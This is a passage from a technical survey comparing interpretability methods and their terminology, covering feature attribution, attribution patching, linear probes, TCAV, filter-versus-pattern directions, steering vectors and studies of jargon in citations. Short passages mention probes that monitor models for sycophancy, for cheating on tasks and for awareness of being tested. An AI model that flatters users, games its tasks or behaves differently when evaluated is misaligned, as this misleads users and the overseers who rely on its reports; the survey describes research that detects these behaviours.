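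Each side has a proof that its method is the only one with certain desirable properties, and the proofs don't conflict because they start from different requirements. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values add up correctly, give absent features zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features equally.

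The term "Shapley value" also leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey describe setting the feature to a fixed reference, drawing it from other data regardless of the features that are present, or averaging over the values it usually takes alongside them. The last two generally give different scores unless the features are independent, so two teams can report different Shapley values for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that authors should state them.

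### Methods that turn out to be the same

A proof can sometimes show that methods with different names always give the same scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and passes it backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer. Although this description doesn't mention gradients, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient times input if every activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, has a graph made of straight lines. ReLU, the most common activation function, meets this condition because it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

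Ancona and colleagues extended this to DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They rewrote a standard version of LRP and the original version of DeepLIFT as gradient calculations with a modified rule at each activation function. From this they proved two results:

- LRP equals gradient times input if the network uses only ReLUs.
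- LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network adds no constants (biases) and its activation functions turn 0 into 0.

In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods therefore agree. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline agrees too, because scaling the whole input does not change the gradient there. This result does not apply to the alarm example, whose upper limit of 1 requires a bias. Most real networks also have biases, so it does not apply to them either.

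Ancona and colleagues also proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, in which case all five are equivalent. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if the scores of any n features add up to the change in output from removing those features together. Occlusion always does so for n = 1, and integrated gradients always does so when n is the total number of features. In the alarm example, occlusion correctly gives 0 for the loss of one sensor but does not show that losing both would silence the alarm. Integrated gradients gives the correct total for losing both sensors but the wrong value for losing one.

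A similar pattern appeared in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. When pixels were changed in order of score, those ranked by occlusion affected the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, those ranked by integrated gradients had the larger effect. Comparing the maps by appearance would not have revealed this. The proposed explanation is that no central pixel matters much alone, but several together do.

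Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring eight methods into one framework, including the plain gradient and the other four defined above. They prove that each method amounts to fitting a simple linear model g to the network f around the input:

g* = the g that minimizes the average loss(f, g) over a neighbourhood of x

The neighbourhood consists of altered inputs, and the loss measures how much g differs from f on them. For the plain gradient, the altered inputs are the original plus a tiny amount of random noise. For integrated gradients, they are the original multiplied by a random fraction. Occlusion and SHAP switch features on and off. Some well-known methods do not fit this description, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image using a late layer of the network.

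Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the network is more complicated than g can express, any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in another. So two methods can disagree about a prediction without either containing a mistake.

Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from data on countries and compared seven of the methods on 100 inputs. The methods fell into two groups that gave similar results. One contained the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other contained gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, SHAP and LIME. These groups roughly match the distinction between sensitivities and contributions, although gradient times input and occlusion do not always add up to the output. Methods in the larger group did best when the test set features to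 zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise.

Researchers disagree about which kind of score is the better explanation. Han and colleagues recommend the gradient or SmoothGrad for continuous data, partly because these methods recover the weights of a linear model, while the unmodified versions of the others return each weight multiplied by its input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the gradient limited because it has no reference point and describes the model only at the exact input. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want the contribution. For the investments, the methods Han and colleagues recommend suit somebody deciding where to put the next dollar, while contributions suit somebody explaining last year's accounts.

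### Attribution inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers use the same mathematics on a model's internal parts. Activation patching, which copies activations between runs, measures a component's effect directly but needs a new run for each one. Attribution patching estimates every component's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues credit it to Neel Nanda in 2023.

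Let M be the output that the researcher is tracking, a the original activation and a′ its replacement. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares two quantities:

true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimate = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

Apart from the sign, the estimate is gradient times input, but it uses activations instead of pixels and takes its baseline from a second run of the model, so it has the same weakness. Suppose M = min(1, h), and patching changes h from 2 to 0. The gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. The true effect is 0 − 1 = −1. A researcher relying on the estimate would discard a component that the output depends on entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues had used this function, written differently, to show why the plain gradient fails as an attribution method.

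Patching in the other direction produces the opposite error, an overestimate. If h goes from 0 to 2, the gradient at the start is 1, so the estimated change is 2, but the output rises by only 1.

Both errors occur in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) finds a fairly weak relationship between the estimates and the true patching effects, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect fit). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The method could still be useful for finding circuits, as the paper's title suggests, because a search depends more on identifying the important connections than on measuring their exact effects.

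*AtP* (2024) traces many of the missed components to saturated attention. Attention compares a "query" from one position in the text with "keys" from others and turns the results into weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is already close to 0 or 1, a small change to a key barely changes it, although replacing the key altogether might. The proposed fix recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This greatly reduced the number of important components the estimate missed.

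*When Attribution Patching Lies* offers a different correction, which uses second derivatives to account for the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. This would not help with min(1, h), because the function is flat around 2, so its second derivative there is also 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient from 2 to 0 and multiplies it by the change in h, which gives the right answer, 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1. But it needs more passes through the model, so it loses some of the speed that made attribution patching attractive.

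Users of attribution patching can run the real patch to see how wrong the estimate was, which gives the method an advantage over attribution to pixels. Deng and colleagues point out that attribution to input features has no such ground truth, and that different ways of evaluating it often lead to different conclusions.

### Features, training data and components

Zhang and colleagues argue that this overlap is part of a larger pattern. In their account, three communities ask what a model's output depends on. Explainable AI researchers score the features of the input, data-centric AI researchers score the training examples, and mechanistic interpretability researchers score components such as neurons. All three use a small set of techniques:

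| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Saliency maps | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The match is closest in the second row, where the Shapley formula stays the same and only the players change. Data Shapley measures how much a training example adds to different subsets of the training data, and Neuron Shapley does the same for neurons. The methods in the last row match nearly as closely. LIME predicts the output from which features are present, Datamodels from which examples were in the training set, and COAR from which components are left intact.

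The gradient methods have less in common. Saliency maps use the gradient of the output with respect to pixels, while attribution patching uses the gradient with respect to activations. Influence functions combine gradients of the training loss with respect to the weights, and need the large table of second derivatives described earlier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the three fields compute gradients for different purposes.

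Their table of methods is useful partly because its gaps suggest new methods. In 2025 they noted that researchers had used second derivatives to attribute outputs to features and to training data, but not to components, and suggested trying this. *When Attribution Patching Lies* used second derivatives for components the following year. The comparison had pointed to a method worth building, though the timing does not show that one paper led to the other.

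Zhang and colleagues also discuss several objections:

- The three areas have developed their own aims and best practices, and may do better apart. A method that scores training examples, for instance, has natural competitors among other ways of selecting data. Zhang and colleagues accept that comparisons within a field are easier this way, but think a shared view suggests research that separate fields would miss.
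- Other classifications may be more helpful within one area. Explainable AI researchers often separate methods that work on any model from those that need access to its internals. Zhang and colleagues reply that this distinction is no use for components, where every method needs that access.
- Some methods fit none of their techniques, such as sparse autoencoders for components or reinforcement learning for valuing data. They concede this and say that their categories cover most of the representative methods.
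- Saphra and Wiegreffe emphasize that communities attach different meanings to the same terms for historical and cultural reasons. Zhang and colleagues regard this as compatible with their position, since fields can differ in what they mean and still share techniques.

The first objection has some merit, because a broad comparison can omit a warning that specialists know. Zhang and colleagues write that multiplying the gradient by the input mitigates saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues had said that it does not solve the problem, and the alarm example shows why. The input is 1 and the gradient is 0, so their product is still 0.

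### Other meanings of both words

In another branch of computer vision, "saliency" refers to what draws a person's attention. Saliency models in that branch predict where people will look in a photograph, and researchers can check the predictions against recorded eye movements. A gradient saliency map instead shows what a classifier responds to, which may be a patch of background that no person would notice.

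A single paper can involve both senses. *Deep saliency* (He and Pugeault, 2018) studies what a network has learned about where people look, by setting individual neurons to chosen values and working backwards to the image patterns each one responds to. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) also looks inside such networks, and says that earlier work had concentrated on where they fail rather than how they compute saliency. A search for "saliency" and "visualizing neural networks" will return papers like these alongside papers on saliency maps as explanations.

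"Attribution" has at least three meanings for language models alone. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates two of them. Suppose a model says that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across. A corroborative attribution is a source that supports the answer, such as a NASA page, even if the model never trained on it. A contributive attribution is a training document that influenced the answer, even if the document doesn't support it. NLP researchers mostly study the first, under names like citation generation and fact-checking, and explainability researchers study the second.

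In mechanistic interpretability, attribution has a third meaning, which is assigning scores to a model's internal components or the connections between them. Some researchers use these scores to draw attribution graphs, which map the steps between a prompt and the model's answer.

Confusing the first two meanings could do more harm than confusing two kinds of heatmap. A correct citation does not show why a model gave its answer, and methods for tracing training data can flag documents unrelated to the answer's content. Worledge and colleagues give legal documents as an example where people need both kinds of attribution. A lawyer has to check a generated document against local law, and may also need to know which training documents its ideas and wording came from. An engineer looking for a training document that led a model to make a false claim needs methods from both literatures, because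 the document must have influenced the answer and must also support the claim.

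## Whether probing and concept testing name the same thing

Probing and concept testing both begin by training a small classifier on a model's activations. In probing, researchers measure the classifier's accuracy, which indicates whether the activations carry some piece of information. In concept testing, they take the direction the classifier has learned and check whether moving the activations that way raises the model's output. The two methods therefore lead to different findings, and a direction that works well for one can work poorly for the other.

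### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented probes as a general tool for studying neural networks. They compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. To find out whether a layer carries a property, such as whether a word is a noun, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run labelled examples through the model and record the layer's activations, a.
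2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from a, without changing the model itself.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on examples it has not seen.

The classifier computes

prediction = softmax(Wa + b)

Training sets the numbers in W and b, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no property, W can be a single list of weights, w. The probe predicts "yes" when w · a + b is positive, so w points from "no" towards "yes".

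Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same labels as the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 94% near the start of the network to 31% near the end. The error fell because the later layers contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. They cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layers, because the network computes each layer from the ones before it. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the raw code of the image file, which holds more information but doesn't let a person recognize the lion quickly. An inaccurate linear probe therefore does not prove that a layer lacks the information.

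A probe's labels can be anything a researcher cares about. NLP researchers trained probes on linguistic labels, and some called these probes "diagnostic classifiers". "Probe", "probing classifier" and "diagnostic classifier" are synonyms in this sense, so a literature search should include all three.

### How concept testing works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. They wanted explanations in terms of concepts that people use, such as stripes, instead of pixels. To find out whether stripes matter to a model's "zebra" score, a researcher would:

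1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos. Some of the experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Record a layer's activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped photos. This is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra photo, calculate whether a small step along v would raise the zebra score.
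5. Count how often it would.

If a(x) is the layer's activations for photo x, and s is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, the last two steps are:

S(x) = ∇s(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photos)

The second and third steps amount to training a linear probe, and Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio to support them. The fourth step resembles computing a gradient saliency map, except that it measures the effect of a concept instead of the effect of each pixel.

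TCAV therefore has the same problem as the plain gradient when a class score has levelled off. The TCAV score also doesn't reflect the size of each effect. If a step towards stripes raised the zebra score by 0.01 in 70 photos and lowered it by 5 in the other 30, the TCAV score would be 0.7, which suggests a positive influence. Kim and colleagues mention that researchers could use a measure that includes size.

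### Information a model has but does not use

A probe can succeed where TCAV finds no effect. A model that screens job applications might represent each applicant's gender, which a probe could detect, even though its scores do not depend on gender. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists this mismatch among the main problems in interpreting probes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call encoding information "expression" and using it "reliance", and note that earlier researchers had already drawn this distinction.

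Fel and colleagues also separated the two in an experiment. They trained an image model to tell waterbirds from land birds, using photos in which every waterbird was on water and every land bird was on land, so the model could classify the birds by background alone. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%.

They then found a direction for the background, using 64 birds that each appeared on both land and water. In further training runs, they penalized the model for being sensitive to that direction. One penalty was the square of S(x), the same quantity that TCAV counts. Applying the various penalties to the model's last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%. With the S(x) penalty, a probe could still identify the background almost perfectly, so the model still had the information even though it had largely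 stopped using it.

The reverse mistake is possible with TCAV. Almost any direction has some effect on a class score, so a meaningless direction will usually get a TCAV score too.

### Control tasks and random concepts

NLP and vision researchers built different safeguards because they worried about different mistakes. NLP researchers worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, with little help from the model. To test for this in a probe that predicts parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which tag belongs to which word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus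 its accuracy on this control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the larger neural network could have got much of its accuracy from memorizing. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. In ELMo, an early language model, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to tell apart.

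Other NLP researchers criticized the test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence. This makes the control task much less like language than the task it is supposed to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe.

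In TCAV, the direction may mean nothing. A layer may have thousands of activations, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any two small sets of photos. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photos. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the score they would expect for a concept with no consistent effect. If it does not, they reject the concept.

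Each check misses the mistake the other was designed to catch. A highly selective probe may have found information that the model never uses. A concept may pass the t-test even if its classifier has memorized the training photos and does badly on new ones. The checks differ because the two groups wanted to know different things, but they do not conflict, so researchers could use both. Neither would catch a direction that is wrong in the same way every time.

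### Two directions with opposite answers

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Stripes raise the first neuron's activation by 1 on average and have no effect on the second's. Brightness and other properties of the photos push both activations up or down together. Among photos with stripes, and among photos without them, each activation has a variance of 1 and the correlation between the two is 0.8.

One candidate for the stripes direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation with stripes minus the average without. Here it is Δ = (1, 0). The other candidate is the direction of the best linear classifier. If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, that is:

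w = Σ⁻¹Δ = (2.78, −2.22)

Σ is the table of variances and covariances, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Stripes do not affect the second neuron, but it gets a large negative weight because it measures brightness, and subtracting it from the first neuron removes much of the noise. For detecting stripes, w is clearly better than the difference in means alone. If half the photos have stripes, a classifier using w is right about 80% of the time, compared with about 69% for the other.

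Now suppose that the gradient of the zebra score is (0.5, 1) for every photo. The two directions give:

- classifier: 0.5 × 2.78 + 1 × (−2.22) = −0.83
- difference in means: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = +0.5

The TCAV score is 0 with the classifier's direction, w, and 1 with the difference in means. The score of 1 is correct, because adding stripes raises the first neuron by 1, which raises the zebra score by 0.5. A step along w also lowers the second neuron, but adding stripes does not. The t-test would not reveal the error, because each new classifier would learn nearly the same direction and give a TCAV score of 0.

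The difference in means can also reflect features other than the concept. If most of the striped photos show animals outdoors and most of the others show rooms, the difference will point partly towards "outdoors". It suits TCAV only if the two sets differ in little besides the concept.

### The same point in three fields

Neuroimaging researchers faced this problem before TCAV existed. They train classifiers on brain recordings to predict, for example, which hand a person is imagining moving. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the relevant brain activity occurs. In their simplest example, one sensor records the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the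 first, so both sensors get equally large weights. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the data a pattern. They proved that researchers can get the pattern for a single signal from its filter:

pattern ∝ Σw

Σ is the covariance of the data. In the zebra example, the conversion turns (2.78, −2.22) back into the direction (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues won *NeuroImage*'s award for the best paper of 2014. The conversion is now available in standard software. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it with the MNE-Python toolbox.

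Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this point to concept activation vectors. They replaced the classifier's direction with the pattern, and proved that the pattern is the difference in means when a concept is either present or absent. In a simulation where the model ignored a concept, the classifier's direction still made the concept appear to have a positive or negative influence, depending on the angle of the noise. They also used artificial bird pictures in which one body part determined the species, so an accurate model had to depend on that part. Patterns gave the strongest possible TCAV result for all three networks, while the classifiers' directions did so for only one.

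Their method also helped correct a model that had learned to associate a timestamp with skin cancer. In the VGG-16 network, the timestamp's share of the attribution fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when they used the pattern, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when they used classifiers. In two other networks, the choice made little difference on this measure. Pahde and colleagues still recommend the classifier's direction for detecting whether a concept is present.

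In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made a similar argument about language models. They looked for a direction that separates true statements, such as correct claims about which country a city is in, from false ones. They observed that logistic regression, a common classifier, tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from other features. They proposed using the difference in means instead, which they called a mass-mean probe.

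Marks and Tegmark then added each direction to the model's activations while it processed a false statement, to see whether it would label the statement as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated the false statement like a true one. They found the directions using statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the classifier's direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate at classifying the statements. The choice of direction mattered much less in the 70-billion-parameter version, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.58.

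The three papers use different names for the same pair of directions:

| Paper | Direction that detects the signal best | Direction in which the data change |
|---|---|---|
| Haufe and colleagues | Extraction filter | Activation pattern |
| Pahde and colleagues | Filter-based vector | Pattern-based vector |
| Marks and Tegmark | Logistic regression probe | Mass-mean direction |

Pahde and colleagues cite Haufe and colleagues, the TCAV paper, and Alain and Bengio. Marks and Tegmark cite Alain and Bengio but not Haufe and colleagues, the TCAV paper, or Pahde and colleagues. A later revision of Pahde and colleagues' paper cites other work from 2023 but not Marks and Tegmark. Haufe and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark both use linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Searching for that name could have connected their papers, but searching for "activation pattern" or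 "mass-mean" would not have.

Personal contact seems to explain the link between neuroimaging and vision better than vocabulary does. The neuroimaging paper and the paper by Pahde and colleagues both have authors at the Technical University of Berlin. Pahde and colleagues also built on a 2018 paper that had applied filters and patterns to explanations of single predictions. Its authors included Sven Dähne, who had worked on the neuroimaging paper, and Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper. A vocabulary barrier therefore probably doesn't explain why TCAV uses classifier directions.

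A vocabulary barrier could explain the missing citations in work on language models, but their absence doesn't prove there was one. The harm there was probably small, because Marks and Tegmark worked out the correction themselves and their experiments on truth added evidence that the older papers lacked. TCAV users who kept relying on classifier directions were at greater risk, since some of their results could have had the wrong sign.

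Later papers cite these literatures together. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, cite Haufe and colleagues alongside Marks and Tegmark. They measured how closely their own probes' weights matched the corresponding patterns in two language models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The median was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, compared with 0.78 in the zebra example, so real probes can differ from their patterns much more than the example suggests. The difference in means matched the pattern almost exactly, at 0.99. Fel and colleagues discuss the choice of direction in a single paragraph that cites all five papers on probes, TCAV, filters and patterns described here.

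Fel and colleagues extend the distinction to sparse autoencoders. The encoder, which detects a feature in the activations, acts as a filter, and the decoder, which writes the feature back, acts as a pattern. They recommend the encoder's direction for detecting a concept and the decoder's for specifying what a model should not depend on.

### Contrast, reading and steering

Several newer names refer to ways of finding or using a direction. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels marking which statements are true. It takes pairs of statements that cannot both be true, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and looks for a direction that puts the two members of each pair far apart. It is a probe in Alain and Bengio's sense, except that it doesn't use labels. In Marks and Tegmark's test on the smaller Llama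 model, contrast-consistent search trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.31, about the same as logistic regression, while the difference in means scored 0.85.

"Representation reading" comes from a 2023 paper on representation engineering by Andy Zou and colleagues. Researchers compare a model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and use the resulting direction to monitor the model. Marks and Tegmark list this work among probes for truthfulness, which fairly describes the reading part.

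A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour:

new activations = a + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers can call the same vector a "probe" when they use it to measure and a "steering vector" when they use it to intervene. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models represent that they are being tested, gets a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. It uses that direction as a probe and then, after rescaling it, as a steering vector.

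Successful probing does not guarantee that steering will work. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the internal states of a model as it reasoned step by step, and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Probes could tell which states led to the right answer, even on questions they had not seen. They averaged 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But turning the model's state towards the average of the directions for a whole task left accuracy unchanged at 46%.

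Using a separate direction for each question raised accuracy to 85%. Building those directions required knowing the correct answers, so the result shows that useful directions exist but doesn't show that anyone can find them for a new question.

Steering also leaves doubt about what a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark built one from likely and unlikely text, without reference to truth. On many of their datasets it was poor at separating true statements from false ones, yet it scored 0.70 at making the smaller Llama model accept false statements. They suggest that the steering worked because likely statements were nearly always true in the test data. A researcher who saw only the steering result might have concluded that the direction represented truth.

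The word "probe" is acquiring a wider meaning. NLP researchers usually predict a property from the activations, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes also predicting the activations from the property. It calls the first a decoding probe and the second an encoding probe, and says that the second is well established in neuroscience. Haufe and colleagues had already used "decoding" and "encoding" for the same two directions of prediction. Here NLP adopted the vocabulary along with the idea, so a search for the terms can find both literatures.

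### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use probes for many purposes outside linguistics. *LPASS* (2025), which uses them in detecting security flaws in code, lists earlier work on hallucinations, document ranking, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fel and colleagues use probes during training to lower a model's reward when its activations suggest that it is cheating on a task.

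Researchers still use probing in the older linguistic sense, with the same safeguards. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random part-of-speech tags to words in African languages, following Hewitt and Liang's control task procedure. Barez and colleagues also explain control tasks and selectivity to AI safety researchers in their review of mechanistic interpretability.

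Ideas have also moved towards NLP. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues ask why models develop the kind of truth direction that Marks and Tegmark studied. Shauli Ravfogel was one of the NLP researchers who complained in 2023 about missing citations. The team trained a one-layer language model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The model first memorized individual facts. Later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next.

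Probe results still depend on details that the word "probe" does not convey. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes on the last token of the prompt (its final word or piece of a word) worked best in the middle or later layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were close to chance after that. For that model, the researchers also reported a score averaged over every token in the prompt.

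## What citation and collaboration data show about jargon

In the largest study of the question, papers full of one field's terms reached fewer readers in other fields, as expected if separate vocabularies slow transfer. But a paper can have an unusual vocabulary because its topic is narrow or its authors know few people in other fields, and it is hard to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the words themselves.

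### How far apart two vocabularies are

Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, took papers from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, and used the citations between them to sort them into fields. They counted how often each field used each phrase, then calculated how efficiently a writer in one field could communicate with a reader in another:

efficiency = entropy ÷ cross-entropy = (−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) ÷ (−Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ)

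Here pᵢ is how often the writer's field uses phrase i, and qᵢ is how often the reader's field uses it. The formula can be understood as a guessing game in which the reader asks yes-or-no questions to identify the writer's next phrase, trying the most familiar phrases first. Entropy is roughly the average number of questions a reader from the writer's own field needs, and cross-entropy is the average for a reader from the other field.

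Suppose one field calls a method "attribution" 80% of the time and "saliency" 20% of the time, while another field does the reverse. Then:

- entropy = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72
- cross-entropy = −(0.8 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.8) ≈ 1.92
- efficiency ≈ 0.72 ÷ 1.92 ≈ 0.38

An efficiency of 1 would mean that both fields use the words at the same rates. Someone who reads both literatures, and so expects each word half the time, has a cross-entropy of 1 and an efficiency of 0.72. That is almost twice as high, although neither field has changed its terms.

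Vilhena and colleagues found that communication between fields becomes less efficient as the fields get further apart in the citation network, and that efficiency falls faster in some areas of science than in others. Jargon split the ecological sciences into separate groups, while the social sciences were relatively integrated.

The measure has two weaknesses for studying transfer. First, it does not distinguish fields that use different words for the same method, as in the example, from fields that use different words because they study different things. Both produce a low score. Second, it misses homonyms. If two fields use "feature" equally often but in different senses, the formula counts this as perfect agreement.

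### Special words and special meanings

Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, dealt with the second weakness by measuring words and meanings separately. They used 12 million abstracts from 2000 to 2019, covering 293 subfields, and scored how strongly each word belongs to each subfield:

score = log(P(t|f) ÷ P(t)) ÷ −log P(t, f)

P(t|f) is word t's share of all the words in subfield f's abstracts. P(t) is its share of a much larger body of text, made up of all the abstracts and a sample of Wikipedia. P(t, f) is the chance that a word picked at random from that larger text is t and comes from subfield f.

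If a subfield supplies 1% of the text, and a word makes up one in every 1,000 of the subfield's words but never appears elsewhere, the word's score is log 100 ÷ −log 0.00001, or 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The highest scores in the real data are close to this, such as 0.404 for "corpora" in NLP. A word that is equally common everywhere scores 0. Lucy and colleagues counted a word as jargon if it scored above 0.1. A word as common in the subfield as the one above reaches that score when it is about three times as frequent there as in the text overall.

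To find specialized meanings, the researchers had a language model suggest five substitutes for each occurrence of a common word, then grouped the occurrences by their substitutes. The top substitute for "bias" was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics and "preference" in cognitive psychology. The researchers then applied the same formula to each meaning. In stereochemistry, the study of how atoms are arranged in molecules, the word "attack" scores −0.04 because other subfields use it more. Its chemical meaning, the addition of atoms to a molecule, scores 0.18.

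Lucy and colleagues checked their scores against Wiktionary, an online dictionary that labels some definitions as belonging to a particular field. They identified more of these labelled words by scoring meanings than by scoring words.

Subfields in mathematics and technology, physics, and economics were especially likely to give common words special meanings. Subfields with more specialized words were not more likely to do this. Machine learning is in the technology group, so counting rare words would probably miss much of its jargon.

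### Which papers get cited, and by whom

Lucy and colleagues then compared the jargon in abstracts from 2000 to 2014 with the citations each paper received over the next five years. They allowed for the length of the abstract, the number of authors and references, and how often papers in the same journal or conference are cited.

They also measured each paper's interdisciplinary impact by multiplying three quantities: the share of all subfields that cite it, how evenly its citations are spread among those subfields, and how different the subfields are from one another. A paper scores highly if many unrelated subfields cite it about equally.

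| Field | Total citations: special words | Total citations: special meanings | Interdisciplinary impact: special words | Interdisciplinary impact: special meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.87 | +0.71 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Mathematics | +1.22 | +1.40 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Physics | +0.47 | −1.04 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Psychology | +0.34 | +3.68 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The numbers are regression coefficients, and a negative one means papers with more of that kind of jargon did worse. Their sizes are not comparable across outcomes, so −0.87 does not mean that special words reduce total citations seven times as much as they reduce interdisciplinary impact.

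The results for total citations vary by field, but those for interdisciplinary impact are much more consistent. Special words were associated with narrower impact in all 19 fields, and special meanings in 13 of them. In computer science, special meanings were associated with more total citations, but from a narrower range of subfields. One possible reason is that a word like "attention" is convenient for insiders, but outsiders don't realize it has a technical meaning.

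These are associations, and Lucy and colleagues say so. Some limits of the data matter particularly for machine learning:

- The labels for subfields are rough. Fewer than two-thirds of papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics carry the label "natural language processing", and the most common label at the International Conference on Machine Learning is "mathematics".
- The method scores single words, while many terms in interpretability are phrases, such as "saliency map" and "concept activation vector".
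- The abstracts stop in 2019, a year before the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public.
- The analysis of interdisciplinary impact covers only papers that at least two subfields had cited. It therefore leaves out papers that never got beyond one subfield, which are the clearest failures of transfer.

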